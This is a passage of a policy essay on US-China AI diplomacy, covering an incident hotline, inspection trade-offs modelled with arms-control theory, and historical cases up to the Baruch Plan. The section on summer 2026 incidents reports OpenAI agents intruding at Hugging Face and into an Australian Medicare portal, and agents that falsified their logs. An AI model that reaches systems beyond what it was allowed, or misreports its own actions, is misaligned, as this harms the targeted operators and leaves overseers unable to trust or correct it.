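| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", by agreement between the leaders | "AI" |
| Dialogue | Exchange of views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September, with no definition of an incident | The same |
| Testing of models | Exchange of best practices, which Bessent expected | Absent from the September list |
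| Military use | A human involved in any major operation, according to Bessent | A general call in November to keep AI under human control |
| Guardrails | Trump and Xi will set some jointly, according to Trump | A general call in November for more coordination on safety risks |

### What multilateral bodies can require

Other forums place even fewer obligations on the two powers. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI, which summarises research, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can talk. Neither can inspect companies or give orders to states, and neither covers military AI. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 produce non-binding declarations. The United States and China both endorsed the first, but the United States declined to sign the one from Paris in 2025. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding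 treaty, but it excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. China has not signed it. The United States signed it in 2024 but is not bound by its terms unless it also ratifies it. These bodies can spread knowledge and give smaller countries a voice, but they cannot make either power report an accident.

### Two incidents from the summer of 2026

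The channel has no public record of use, but an incident involving OpenAI gives some idea of how quickly information moves. An intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible only on July 20, four days after the disclosure, according to its August technical report.

The other case took much longer. On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of this in August, 44 to 74 days later. Australia learned of it on September 10, 84 days after the event and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did. One case can't show how long such delays normally are, and the length of this one doesn't measure the harm. But Australia is a close American ally with no reason to suspect an American attack, so this was about as easy a disclosure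 as an AI company is likely to face.

A hotline between governments would not have shortened the first part of that delay, and could have shortened the second only if OpenAI had promptly told the US government and the US government had passed the news on.

### An alert from Washington to Beijing

Suppose the agent had entered a Chinese health portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction for cases like this. He also says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Several other things have to go right before anyone in Washington can try to give that assurance.

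The company first has to notice the intrusion. The September texts don't require anyone to monitor agents or keep reliable logs, and the agents at Hugging Face falsified theirs. If the agent runs on an open model, which anyone can download, there may be no company monitoring it, and the two governments would have to argue about which of them is responsible for it. The Chinese operators of the portal might also find the intruder before the company does. Beijing would then want to use the channel to ask Washington about it, and the texts leave open whether Washington would have to reply.

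Next, the company has to tell its own government. Paul Triolo's point that both countries first need domestic reporting rules matters most at this step, because a company that fears lawsuits has good reason to spend another week checking its facts before it reports. The two governments have not announced a common deadline or named the agencies that should receive the reports. Triolo told VOA that the work would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could sit in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The US Treasury negotiated the channel, but its officials are probably not the right people to interpret an agent's logs.

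Someone in Washington then has to decide whether to notify Beijing. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The Medicare intrusion would clearly meet Triolo's description but might not meet Chan's, since an agent can enter a portal without shutting anything down. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments to the news agency AFP whether a stolen model or a market crash would count too. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The September texts leave open whether a government should report a laboratory accident that is extremely alarming but does not affect the other country.

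If the threshold were so low that Washington had to report every AI agent that strayed onto a Chinese website, Chinese officials would soon stop treating the messages as urgent. They would have more reason to take each message seriously under a high threshold, but Washington would then not report small incidents that might have helped both sides anticipate a larger one.

If Washington does send a message, someone in Beijing has to receive it and be able to act on it. Wu also asked who sits at each end, and neither government has said publicly. A technical office could understand the message but might have no authority over security services already treating the intrusion as an attack. A senior official would have that authority but would need someone to explain the message. Sisson says news of an incident in nuclear command systems, or in similarly critical infrastructure, should reach both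 leaders quickly. That requires a rule about which messages go straight to the leaders, and staff who answer at any hour. Earlier Chinese hotlines have not always had such staff.

The Chinese government must then work out what happened. It has the portal's records and an American assurance that the intrusion was an accident, but an attacker would give the same assurance. American officials could support theirs by sharing the company's logs or the agent's instructions, or by offering to let Chinese experts question the engineers, but they have not committed to doing any of this.

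Suspicion between the two countries makes the assurance harder to accept. In early December, *Hackeri asociați cu China ar fi folosit inteligența artificială* (Dumitrescu, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that hackers linked to China had used an AI tool called Artex against CIA and FBI networks. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. No government will use an incident channel to report its own espionage, so the channel can help only with events that neither government intended. But the official who takes the call may not know whether the event was intended.

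The texts do not require either country to shut the agent down, help repair the damage or pay for it. They also do not require the injured country to hold back from retaliation while the two sides investigate. After the call, the governments are back to ordinary bargaining. The injured one may reasonably want to publish what it has learned, which would make the other less willing to call next time.

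Even so, the call could change how China responds. If Chinese officials have found a foreign intruder in a hospital network and are deciding whether to strike back, an American who calls within the hour, names the company and says that the agent is already off can change their decision. This works only if the company is alert, the American government is honest and the Chinese officials want a reason not to strike back. A call that comes after 84 days of silence is too late to affect that decision.

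### Chip controls three days before a summit

The November meeting also showed how the two governments handle disputes that the AI dialogue does not cover. On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. Earlier rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, and the new ones targeted those that rented the same chips in foreign data centres, especially in Southeast Asia, to train their models. On November 17, Beijing threatened countermeasures. On November 19, Xi greeted Trump warmly in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account of their meeting did not mention chips.

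The two governments kept quarrelling around the time of the meeting. On the day the leaders met, the US communications regulator restricted Chinese carriers' access to American phone numbers. China's commerce ministry said this went against the understandings between the two presidents, according to JawaPos' *AS Perketat Akses Telekomunikasi Tiongkok, Beijing Ancam Balasan atas Kebijakan FCC* (2026). Beijing called the new chip rules "economic coercion", according to *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, a December 1 Associated Press report carried by WPXI. By then, Washington had also warned American companies that doing business in China was becoming riskier.

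This gives some support to muddling through. Because the dialogue and the chip controls are formally unconnected, Beijing could denounce the controls without cancelling the talks. Under a detailed agreement that covered chips, a sudden change in American export rules might have been a breach, and Beijing would have had to decide whether to suspend its own obligations. Bessent also treated the subjects as separate, saying that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding on military decisions. He called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

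But keeping chips out of the talks means that neither side can trade access to them for restraint or inspection. Compute is what Beijing most obviously wants from Washington, and what Washington would most want to limit if it became seriously worried about Chinese AI. The dialogue may also have survived mainly because so little depends on it. A harder test would come if Beijing had to choose between retaliating over chips and receiving an urgent warning about an American AI agent.

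Much of the stability also depends on Trump and Xi personally. "As long as you and I are in charge", Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, there would never be a problem. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions strong enough that the presidents don't have to intervene in every dispute. By that standard, the AI dialogue has not yet achieved much. The two leaders are due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027. In Miami they will have an early chance to define the guardrails that Trump announced, or at least to name who would take a call from the other side.

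### What the channel could realistically do

Chris McGuire attributes the modest results to the AI race. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. Chan thinks the American lead helps the talks, because Trump's confidence in it makes him feel freer to approve them. They can both be right, since a leader who feels ahead may be willing to talk even if China, hoping to catch up, has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind. Chan therefore considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

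All of them see some value in the talks. McGuire thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the danger and what it can do about it at home. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. This may be the best argument for starting with an imperfect channel, since officials who have already exchanged a few routine messages about minor incidents will find it easier to judge an alarming one.

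Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful even when relations are tense, but that whether it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. That is hard because the details that make an alert useful are often secret. American officials explaining how an agent entered a Chinese network may have to reveal what their newest models can do, and Chinese officials asking for help may have to admit which of their systems were open to attack.

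## What new vulnerabilities would a leader accept by signing?

A new vulnerability is a specific way in which joining an agreement exposes a state to spying, sabotage, cheating or loss of a lead. American officials may have to reveal some secrets to explain a single accident to Beijing, but a detailed agreement would require them to give foreign inspectors years of access to the data centres where American companies train their models. There are several other vulnerabilities, and they don't affect the United States and China equally.

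### What each country would expose

An inspector who has to decide whether a training run is legal needs to see much of how the company trains its models, and may learn techniques that his own country's companies lack. American companies are ahead, so Chinese inspectors would probably learn more than American inspectors would.

China would lose other kinds of secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections harm a closed state more, because foreigners may learn things that a free press would already have reported, such as the condition of the economy or dissension in the army. A register of chips would also show how many smuggled American chips Chinese companies are running, which would help Washington close the smuggling routes. Leicht counts oversight of smuggling among the drawbacks particular to China.

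A declared data centre is also easier to attack. A rival can already find the largest ones from the electricity they use, but a register would show which buildings matter most, and inspectors would learn about the power supply, the cooling and the guards. Both MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A would move scattered chips into fewer places, which would make them easier to attack as well as to inspect. The risk is probably greater for China, which has fewer chips, so a few strikes could destroy a larger share of them.

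A leader who signs also risks slowing down while the other country carries on in secret. The harm depends on the detection lag, which is the time between a violation and the moment the other side knows of it and can respond. Washington has more to fear, because employees and journalists make it hard to keep a large American project quiet, while people in China can speak less freely. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials had the same complaint about the Soviet Union. Beijing has reason to worry too, because if each country hid the same small percentage of its chips, the American secret programme would be larger.

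Which country loses most depends on the terms. A common ceiling on AI capabilities would hurt the United States most, because China could catch up while American companies waited. Freezing each country's stock of chips at its present size would instead keep China behind the United States.

A government would also come to depend on a body that its rival can block. Suppose American intelligence found signs of a hidden data centre in China. Under MIRI's draft, Washington would have to request an inspection from a council on which China has a veto. Without that veto, foreign officials could order an American company to admit inspectors over the president's objection. Neutral inspectors would help only if both governments trusted them. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state may suspect a neutral monitor of bias, or fear that the rival's spies have infiltrated it. American intelligence did infiltrate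 the UN inspection teams in Iraq, so Beijing has more reason than Washington to fear this.

Finally, a deal would hurt AI companies. Leicht expects them to wait longer before releasing each model, and under a cap as low as MIRI's they could not train a new frontier model at all. American companies would lose more because they build most of these models. Some Chinese companies might gain if a deal gave them legal access to American chips.

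Governments can't simply negotiate each of these risks down separately. If Washington keeps Chinese inspectors out of its most sensitive buildings, it must expect Beijing to do the same, which raises the chance of missing a hidden project. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, notes that much of the discussion of arms control is about how to prove compliance without becoming easier to spy on.

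### Too little inspection or too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model of this problem, one state may arm in secret while another watches and can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming itself. Arming and conflict waste resources the two could have divided, so a deal could leave both better off.

In each period the arming state can cheat at a cost *k*, and its attempt succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. Spies and satellites alone provide some level of τ, and inspectors raise it. Cheating must not pay, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Slightly rearranged, it is:

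[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*/δ

*S* is the two states' combined savings from having a deal, and the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off the arming state would be with its new weapons than under the punishment for cheating. The factor δ, a little below 1, makes future gains count for less than present ones. The left side is the reward that a cheating state can expect to lose, since the deal ends if the other state detects the attempt or if the new weapons appear. The right side is what the cheating state can expect to gain. With everything else fixed, the condition sets a minimum for τ.

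The security requirement sets a maximum. What inspectors learn may help their government attack, or build the right counter-weapons. Call the value it could expect from such a conflict *E*(τ), which may rise as inspections become more thorough. The deal can survive only if:

1 + δ*E*(τ) + *C* ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Each period is worth 1, so the right side is the total the two states have to divide, now and in the future. *C* is what the inspected state can expect if it shuts the inspectors out and then arms. The 1 on the left is the current period, which passes before the watching state can use what it has learned. If the left side is larger, no division of the total can satisfy both states, so at least one will do better by breaking the deal.

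An agreement is possible only if the minimum inspection needed to deter cheating is no higher than the maximum the states can accept without revealing too much. Suppose a deal saves the two states 10 units, an attempt to cheat succeeds one time in ten, and success is worth 64 units. Ignoring the small effort of trying, the cheat expects to gain 0.1 × 64 = 6.4. Inspectors must then detect a failed attempt with a probability of at least 0.6, which makes the expected loss of the deal's savings (0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) × 10 = 6.4 as well. If inspections with a detection probability above 0.4 would reveal too much, no agreement is possible.

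Inspection methods that reveal less for the same chance of detection might raise the maximum from 0.4 to 0.5, which is still below the minimum. The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat, and it falls to 0.4 only if successful cheating is worth 46 units instead of 64. With both changes, any level from 0.4 to 0.5 would work.

The terms of an agreement can make cheating less tempting. For example, Coe and Vaynman say that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs would matter less. By the same reasoning, a secret AI project would gain less under Plan A, where everybody has fairly advanced models, than under MIRI's draft, where it might soon be far ahead of anything legal.

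If inspections revealed nothing useful except whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Inspectors could watch everything, so the other state would know of a violation at once and could respond just as effectively as it would have without a deal. The possibility that AI will give someone a decisive advantage therefore doesn't by itself rule out an agreement.

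This result assumes that a deal does not itself weaken a state's ability to respond, which may not hold for AI. If a country shut down its frontier projects five years ago and its researchers have found other work, restarting the projects may take a long time. Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state reveals new weapons as soon as it has them, to get a better bargain. A government with a superintelligent system might prefer to keep it secret and use it.

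The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to look at. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because ships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. AI is somewhere in between. A data centre is as easy to spot as a shipyard, but a forbidden training run can look much like a permitted one until somebody examines what the chips are computing. Companies own most data centres, which eases the trade-off because inspectors learn fewer military secrets there than on an army base.

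Governments can also make inspection easier by banning a broader range of technology. Coe and Vaynman observe that the powers between the world wars could have banned all motor vehicles, so that nobody had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. MIRI's cap has a similar effect, since it covers ordinary commercial AI models along with dangerous ones. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out the cost of such bans to the civilian economy, which for AI would be very large.

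### Three arms races

Coe and Vaynman test the model on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. Saddam slept in the palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also protected him from assassins. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

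Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons. A future American president could easily make the same mistake about a locked data centre in China, as could a Chinese leader about one in Virginia.

Inspections can hurt a country by showing its weakness to its friends. Between the world wars, governments limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on air forces would have needed them, because factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers. Britain refused to admit inspectors because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. It was particularly worried about France, which was relying on a British promise of help against Germany and might have stopped believing it after learning of the shortages.

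In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty kept inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory and gave them a sensor to distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones without revealing much about the permitted ones. Satellites had made inspectors unnecessary for an earlier agreement on missile launchers.

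These cases fit the model well, but they can't show how often the trade-off prevents a deal. Coe and Vaynman say the three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending a better method of inspection would have saved. It is also hard to know in advance whether the trade-off is severe. Soviet leaders accepted inspections partly because they had decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence rather than vital secrets. If they had remained as suspicious as before, they would have judged the same inspections too dangerous. So the theory explains past refusals better than it predicts when leaders will change their minds.

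### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test ban talks of 1962 and 1963 show that two governments can come close to agreement and still fail. Both could detect atmospheric tests from a distance, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. Washington therefore wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), American officials usually discussed 20 inspections a year, which was meant to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union. Moscow usually offered three, and withdrew that offer in late 1961.

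At the end of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three inspections. He believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said Washington might accept two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, told him that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, and that this was already a large concession. Khrushchev answered that he considered inspections unnecessary and had offered them only to reach an agreement.

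By April 1963 the gap had narrowed, with Kennedy asking for seven inspections a year and Khrushchev offering three. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the difference "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), mentions a quota covering several years, which would give inspectors more flexibility than a yearly one. According to the letter, Khrushchev wanted to settle the number first and thought the rest would be easy, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to know how an inspection would work before fixing it. Privately, Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

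If 20 inspections covered a fifth of the unidentified tremors, there were about a hundred such tremors a year. Inspectors choosing among them at random would have had a 7 per cent chance of visiting the site of a single secret test under the Western proposal of seven inspections a year, and a 3 per cent chance under the Soviet proposal of three. In practice they would have gone to the most suspicious sites, which would have improved their chances, but the four extra inspections in the Western proposal would not have made cheating impossible.

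Khrushchev saw any foreign inspector as a risk. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site, as long as the inspectors could make sure they had come to the right place, but he admitted that a tremor might occur near a secret military installation and called this "a real problem". Khrushchev had some grounds for suspicion, since American officials under President Eisenhower had hoped that inspections would help open up Soviet society.

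The trade-off between transparency and security was one of several obstacles to a nuclear test ban. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing however much inspectors could see, and their opposition could have blocked a treaty in the Senate. American officials had also asked for more inspections than they needed because, as Burr and Montford note, they had relied on data that exaggerated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes.

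In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Each could monitor the others without on-site inspection (Itemlive, *JFK's arms control treaty still major milestone*, 2013). The treaty largely ended the superpowers' contribution to radioactive fallout, but they moved their tests underground and went on developing nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that covered only what satellites can see would probably have a similar result, with companies building fewer giant data centres and putting more work into algorithms.

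### Would either government admit inspectors?

Leicht thinks that both powers face "politically untenable costs" if they make AI rules verifiable. Researchers have made verification more technically feasible, he says, but they haven't made it acceptable to governments this suspicious of each other. Common standards for other civilian technologies did not require countries to share information that mattered to their security. He expects AI agreements to resemble disarmament treaties, which are hard to enforce and have usually come about only in dire circumstances.

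Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, also call enforceable agreements politically untenable at present for both the United States and China, but for different reasons. They say Washington has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home if it wanted to. They attribute only China's refusal to verification, saying it cannot accept outsiders' access to confidential model weights and training.

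The evidence for the Chinese half of this claim is thin. Wilkinson and colleagues cite no source for it, and Leicht says he is not an expert on China. Their wording is also too similar to count them as independent sources. Some Chinese companies have already published the weights of leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, so an inspector would have no secret weights to steal for those models. Inspections could still expose the companies' training methods, their unreleased models and the origin of their chips.

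Neither government seems willing to accept intrusive inspections today. That may change, since Moscow also refused inspectors for decades before it accepted them in 1987. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves think a crisis could make governments agree to things they now reject.

### The risks of staying out

A leader who refuses inspections can still lose secrets, because both countries have spies and hackers, and engineers change jobs and talk. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the harm from an inspection depends on how much it adds to what the other side already knows. If Chinese intelligence has already stolen an American training method, a Chinese inspector who sees it does little further damage.

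This argument is sound, but nobody outside the intelligence services can say how far it applies. Stolen information is often incomplete or out of date, and a thief can't always tell whether it is genuine, whereas an inspector can ask questions and come back next month. Spies may also be good at stealing designs but bad at finding hidden data centres. In that case, a country would have lost many of its secrets without gaining any assurance that its rival was complying. If spies were good at both, the two governments could do without inspectors, as they did with battleships.

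A reluctant leader must also compare the risks of signing with the risks of not signing. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, accepted that some Soviet tests might escape the inspectors. He still thought that "the risk to the United States without a test ban treaty was greater" than with one, because more countries would then be free to test. An American president who has signed an AI agreement has reason to fear a hidden Chinese project, but without an agreement China could run the same project openly and on a larger scale. The added danger of signing is that the United States would have slowed down in the meantime. Without an agreement, both countries also bear the whole risk that one of them will lose control of a system it built in a hurry.

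A reader of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI objected that a country signing it would hand power to a body from which it could never take it back. The reader called the withdrawal terms "undercooked", asked what superpower would harm itself this way, and recalled that Moscow had not agreed to UN control of nuclear weapons even after the Second World War. One of the drafters conceded that the group had no particular expertise in withdrawal terms. But he imagined governments adopting the treaty only once some world leaders were seriously worried about superintelligence. Countries that refused would then lose access to AI chips, so he thought staying out would not look very attractive.

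The reader was still worried about how the agreement would begin. If China proposed it, Americans could accuse China of trying to slow them down. Even if both leaders were worried about superintelligence, they would have to persuade the politicians and business leaders who support them before any other country had joined.

That objection seems right for the two great powers, and the reply doesn't answer it. The threat of losing chips could persuade Brazil or France to join an existing coalition, but there is no coalition until Washington and Beijing have both signed. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, but China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American chip and defence companies depend on, so neither can easily force the other to sign. An American president would therefore sign only if he believed that the danger was real and that his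 country could not avoid it by winning the race.

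## How do leaders weigh an uncertain catastrophe against an immediate vulnerability?

An agreement can be worth signing even if a president isn't sure that AI will cause a catastrophe. Suppose his advisers put the chance of one at 5 per cent and think an agreement would cut it to 3 per cent. If he counts the catastrophe as a loss of 100, the agreement reduces his expected loss by 2 (0.02 × 100). But it also adds a 10 per cent chance of a strategic loss, perhaps because the other country cheats and takes the lead. If he counts that as a loss of 10, it adds an expected loss of 1 (0.1 × 10), which is less than the reduction of 2, so he signs.

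Now suppose he counts only 30 per cent of the gain, because the rest would come after he leaves office or because he doesn't believe everything his advisers tell him. The gain falls to 0.6 and he refuses, although the danger and the agreement are the same as before. All these numbers are imaginary, but they follow a simple rule, which is to sign if:

*s* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *C* > *q* × *L*

Here *p*₀ is the chance of catastrophe without the agreement, *p*₁ is the chance with it, and *C* is how bad the catastrophe would be. The added chance of a strategic loss is *q*, and *L* is how bad that loss would be. The leader counts a share *s* of the gain. In the example, he signs only if *s* is above one half.

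The rule is slightly one-sided because it discounts only the gain, when a strategic loss might also come years later. But a country begins to expose its secrets the day inspectors arrive, and presidents can easily believe that a rival might cheat.

People disagree so widely about the chance of catastrophe that the other terms may hardly matter. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says in an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026) that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even under Plan A. If the plan cuts the chance from 50 per cent to 15, it gains 35 on the scale above. A leader who counted only 30 per cent of that gain would still gain 10.5, and would sign even if the strategic loss were certain. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and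 Reactions to Plan A*, finds the scenario so implausible that he doesn't know where to start. Mowshowitz disagrees, but accepts that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan.

### How people choose in experiments

Even people who agree on the probabilities don't always choose the option with the best average outcome. They tend to play safe with gains and take risks to avoid a sure loss. In *Prospect Theory*, published in 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave hypothetical choices to students and university staff. One was between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Of 95 people, 80 per cent took the certain sum, though the gamble was worth 3,200 on average. When the same sums were losses, 92 per cent preferred the gamble, though its average loss was larger.

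A leader who regards his country's lead in AI as already his may see an agreement as a sure loss and prefer to gamble on the race. But if his starting point is a safe world, he may see the race as the reckless choice. The political scientist Jack Levy has pointed out that prospect theory doesn't specify which starting point a leader will use, so decisions are easy to explain afterwards but hard to predict.

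Kahneman and Tversky also described an insurance policy that costs half the usual premium but has only an even chance of covering the damage. Of 95 Stanford students, 80 per cent turned it down. An AI agreement that cuts a risk from 5 per cent to 3 is similar, because the leader gives something up for it and remains in danger.

In 1992 the two psychologists estimated, from the choices of 25 graduate students, how strongly people react to losses of different sizes and probabilities. On their estimates, people treat a 3 per cent chance of a loss as if it were about 8 per cent, 5 per cent as if it were 11, and 10 per cent as if it were 17. A loss of 100 also feels less than eight times as bad as a loss of 10. With these estimates, the president in the example would sign only if he counted at least about 73 per cent of the gain, instead of 50, so the bias works moderately against the agreement.

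Experiments on politicians are more useful here than experiments on students. For *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Jona Linde and Barbara Vis gave nearly fifty Dutch members of parliament standard gambles for money and some hypothetical political decisions. The politicians departed from the simple rule in the direction that prospect theory predicts, though somewhat less than other people do. When a decision involved both votes and policy, votes influenced what they regarded as a loss more than policy did. For *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues tested several hundred sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They found that politicians were more likely than ordinary citizens to stick to whichever option the researchers labelled the status quo, which on AI is having no agreement.

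Joshua Kertzer compared 162 effects from 48 pairs of experiments, one in each pair on elites and one on the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups. So the student results are probably a fair guide to leaders' general tendencies, though none of these experiments asked anyone to risk a country's security.

In an experiment closer to the signing of a treaty, Emilie Hafner-Burton, Brad LeVeck and colleagues asked 92 members of the American policy elite and 509 students about a hypothetical trade agreement. Participants were more willing to ratify it if it had an enforcement mechanism, and patient participants preferred agreements with more members and larger long-term benefits. This counts against the idea that leaders always want the loosest deal available. But the result may not apply to an AI agreement, which, unlike a trade agreement,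 could require a country to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

Psychologists also study how people react to dangers that seem unlikely or far away in time or place. Alexa Spence and two colleagues surveyed 1,822 people in Britain and found that those who felt climate change was close to them were generally more worried about it. But people who expected it to do serious harm in distant, developing countries were also more willing to act. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that participants worried more about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about human extinction. Headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms.

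### Who would get the blame?

If the president in the example signed the agreement, he could not prove that it had prevented a catastrophe, but he could be blamed for the harm it caused. In 95 futures out of 100, the catastrophe would not have happened even without the agreement. In two more, the agreement would prevent it, but the public could not tell those two from the 95. In the other three, the catastrophe would happen despite the agreement, and critics would say that it had failed. Across all 100 futures, ten would include a strategic loss that everybody could trace to his signature.

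In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared presidential votes in American counties with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparation, although each dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars of later damage. People also judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm caused by doing nothing. When Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked students about a vaccine that would itself kill a few children, many refused it even if the disease would kill more.

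But a president can also win credit for signing an agreement, long before anyone knows whether it works. KJZZ reports that Donald Trump brought up his quest for a Nobel Peace Prize in the briefing where he announced joint guardrails with Xi Jinping. Such credit gives a leader a reason to announce an agreement but much less reason to make it strict. Refusing to sign is politically risky too, because people may blame a leader for an accident if he had publicly dismissed the danger.

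### Bargaining at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other, and each also needs the consent of people at home, who may include a legislature, an army or a business lobby. A government's win-set is Putnam's term for the agreements those people would accept. A deal is possible only where the two governments' win-sets overlap.

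Suppose the two governments are negotiating how many AI chips China may have for every 100 in the United States. The people whose support Xi needs would accept at least 50, and the US Senate would accept at most 60, so any number from 50 to 60 is possible. If a spying scandal then lowers the Senate's limit to 45, no deal is possible, even if the president would still accept 55. Putnam also noticed that a small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that his legislature won't accept more.

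The range of treaties the United States can ratify is unusually small because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 out of 100 can block one. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it. A president can avoid this vote by making a political commitment that isn't legally binding, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015. But the next president can abandon it just as easily, and Donald Trump did so in 2018. Beijing would consider that before giving up anything it could not quickly get back. China's legislature is unlikely to vote down an agreement Xi signs, but he still needs officers and officials to carry it out.

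Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. In Putnam's terms, Washington would settle the domestic bargain before the foreign one, and it would give up part of what it could have traded with China.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to control atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining, and inspect all others. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and then deal with controls.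 A UN commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

Fear of vulnerability explains the American terms fairly well. President Harry Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. Moscow would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had their bombs. In *The Quest for Security*, the historian Barton Bernstein argued that neither government would accept the risks of the other's plan.

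Other causes may have been enough by themselves to defeat the Baruch Plan. Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb within weeks of Hiroshima, and Soviet scientists achieved their first chain reaction in the same week as the UN vote. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, Stalin thought that the American weapon had upset the balance of power and that he needed his own to restore it. He saw the American monopoly as the danger, and the plan would have left it in place for years, so he wasn't weighing a shared catastrophe against the risks of an agreement. Domestic politics mattered too, because Truman had chosen Baruch partly to reassure the Senate, and Baruch insisted on removing the veto.

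### Reykjavik

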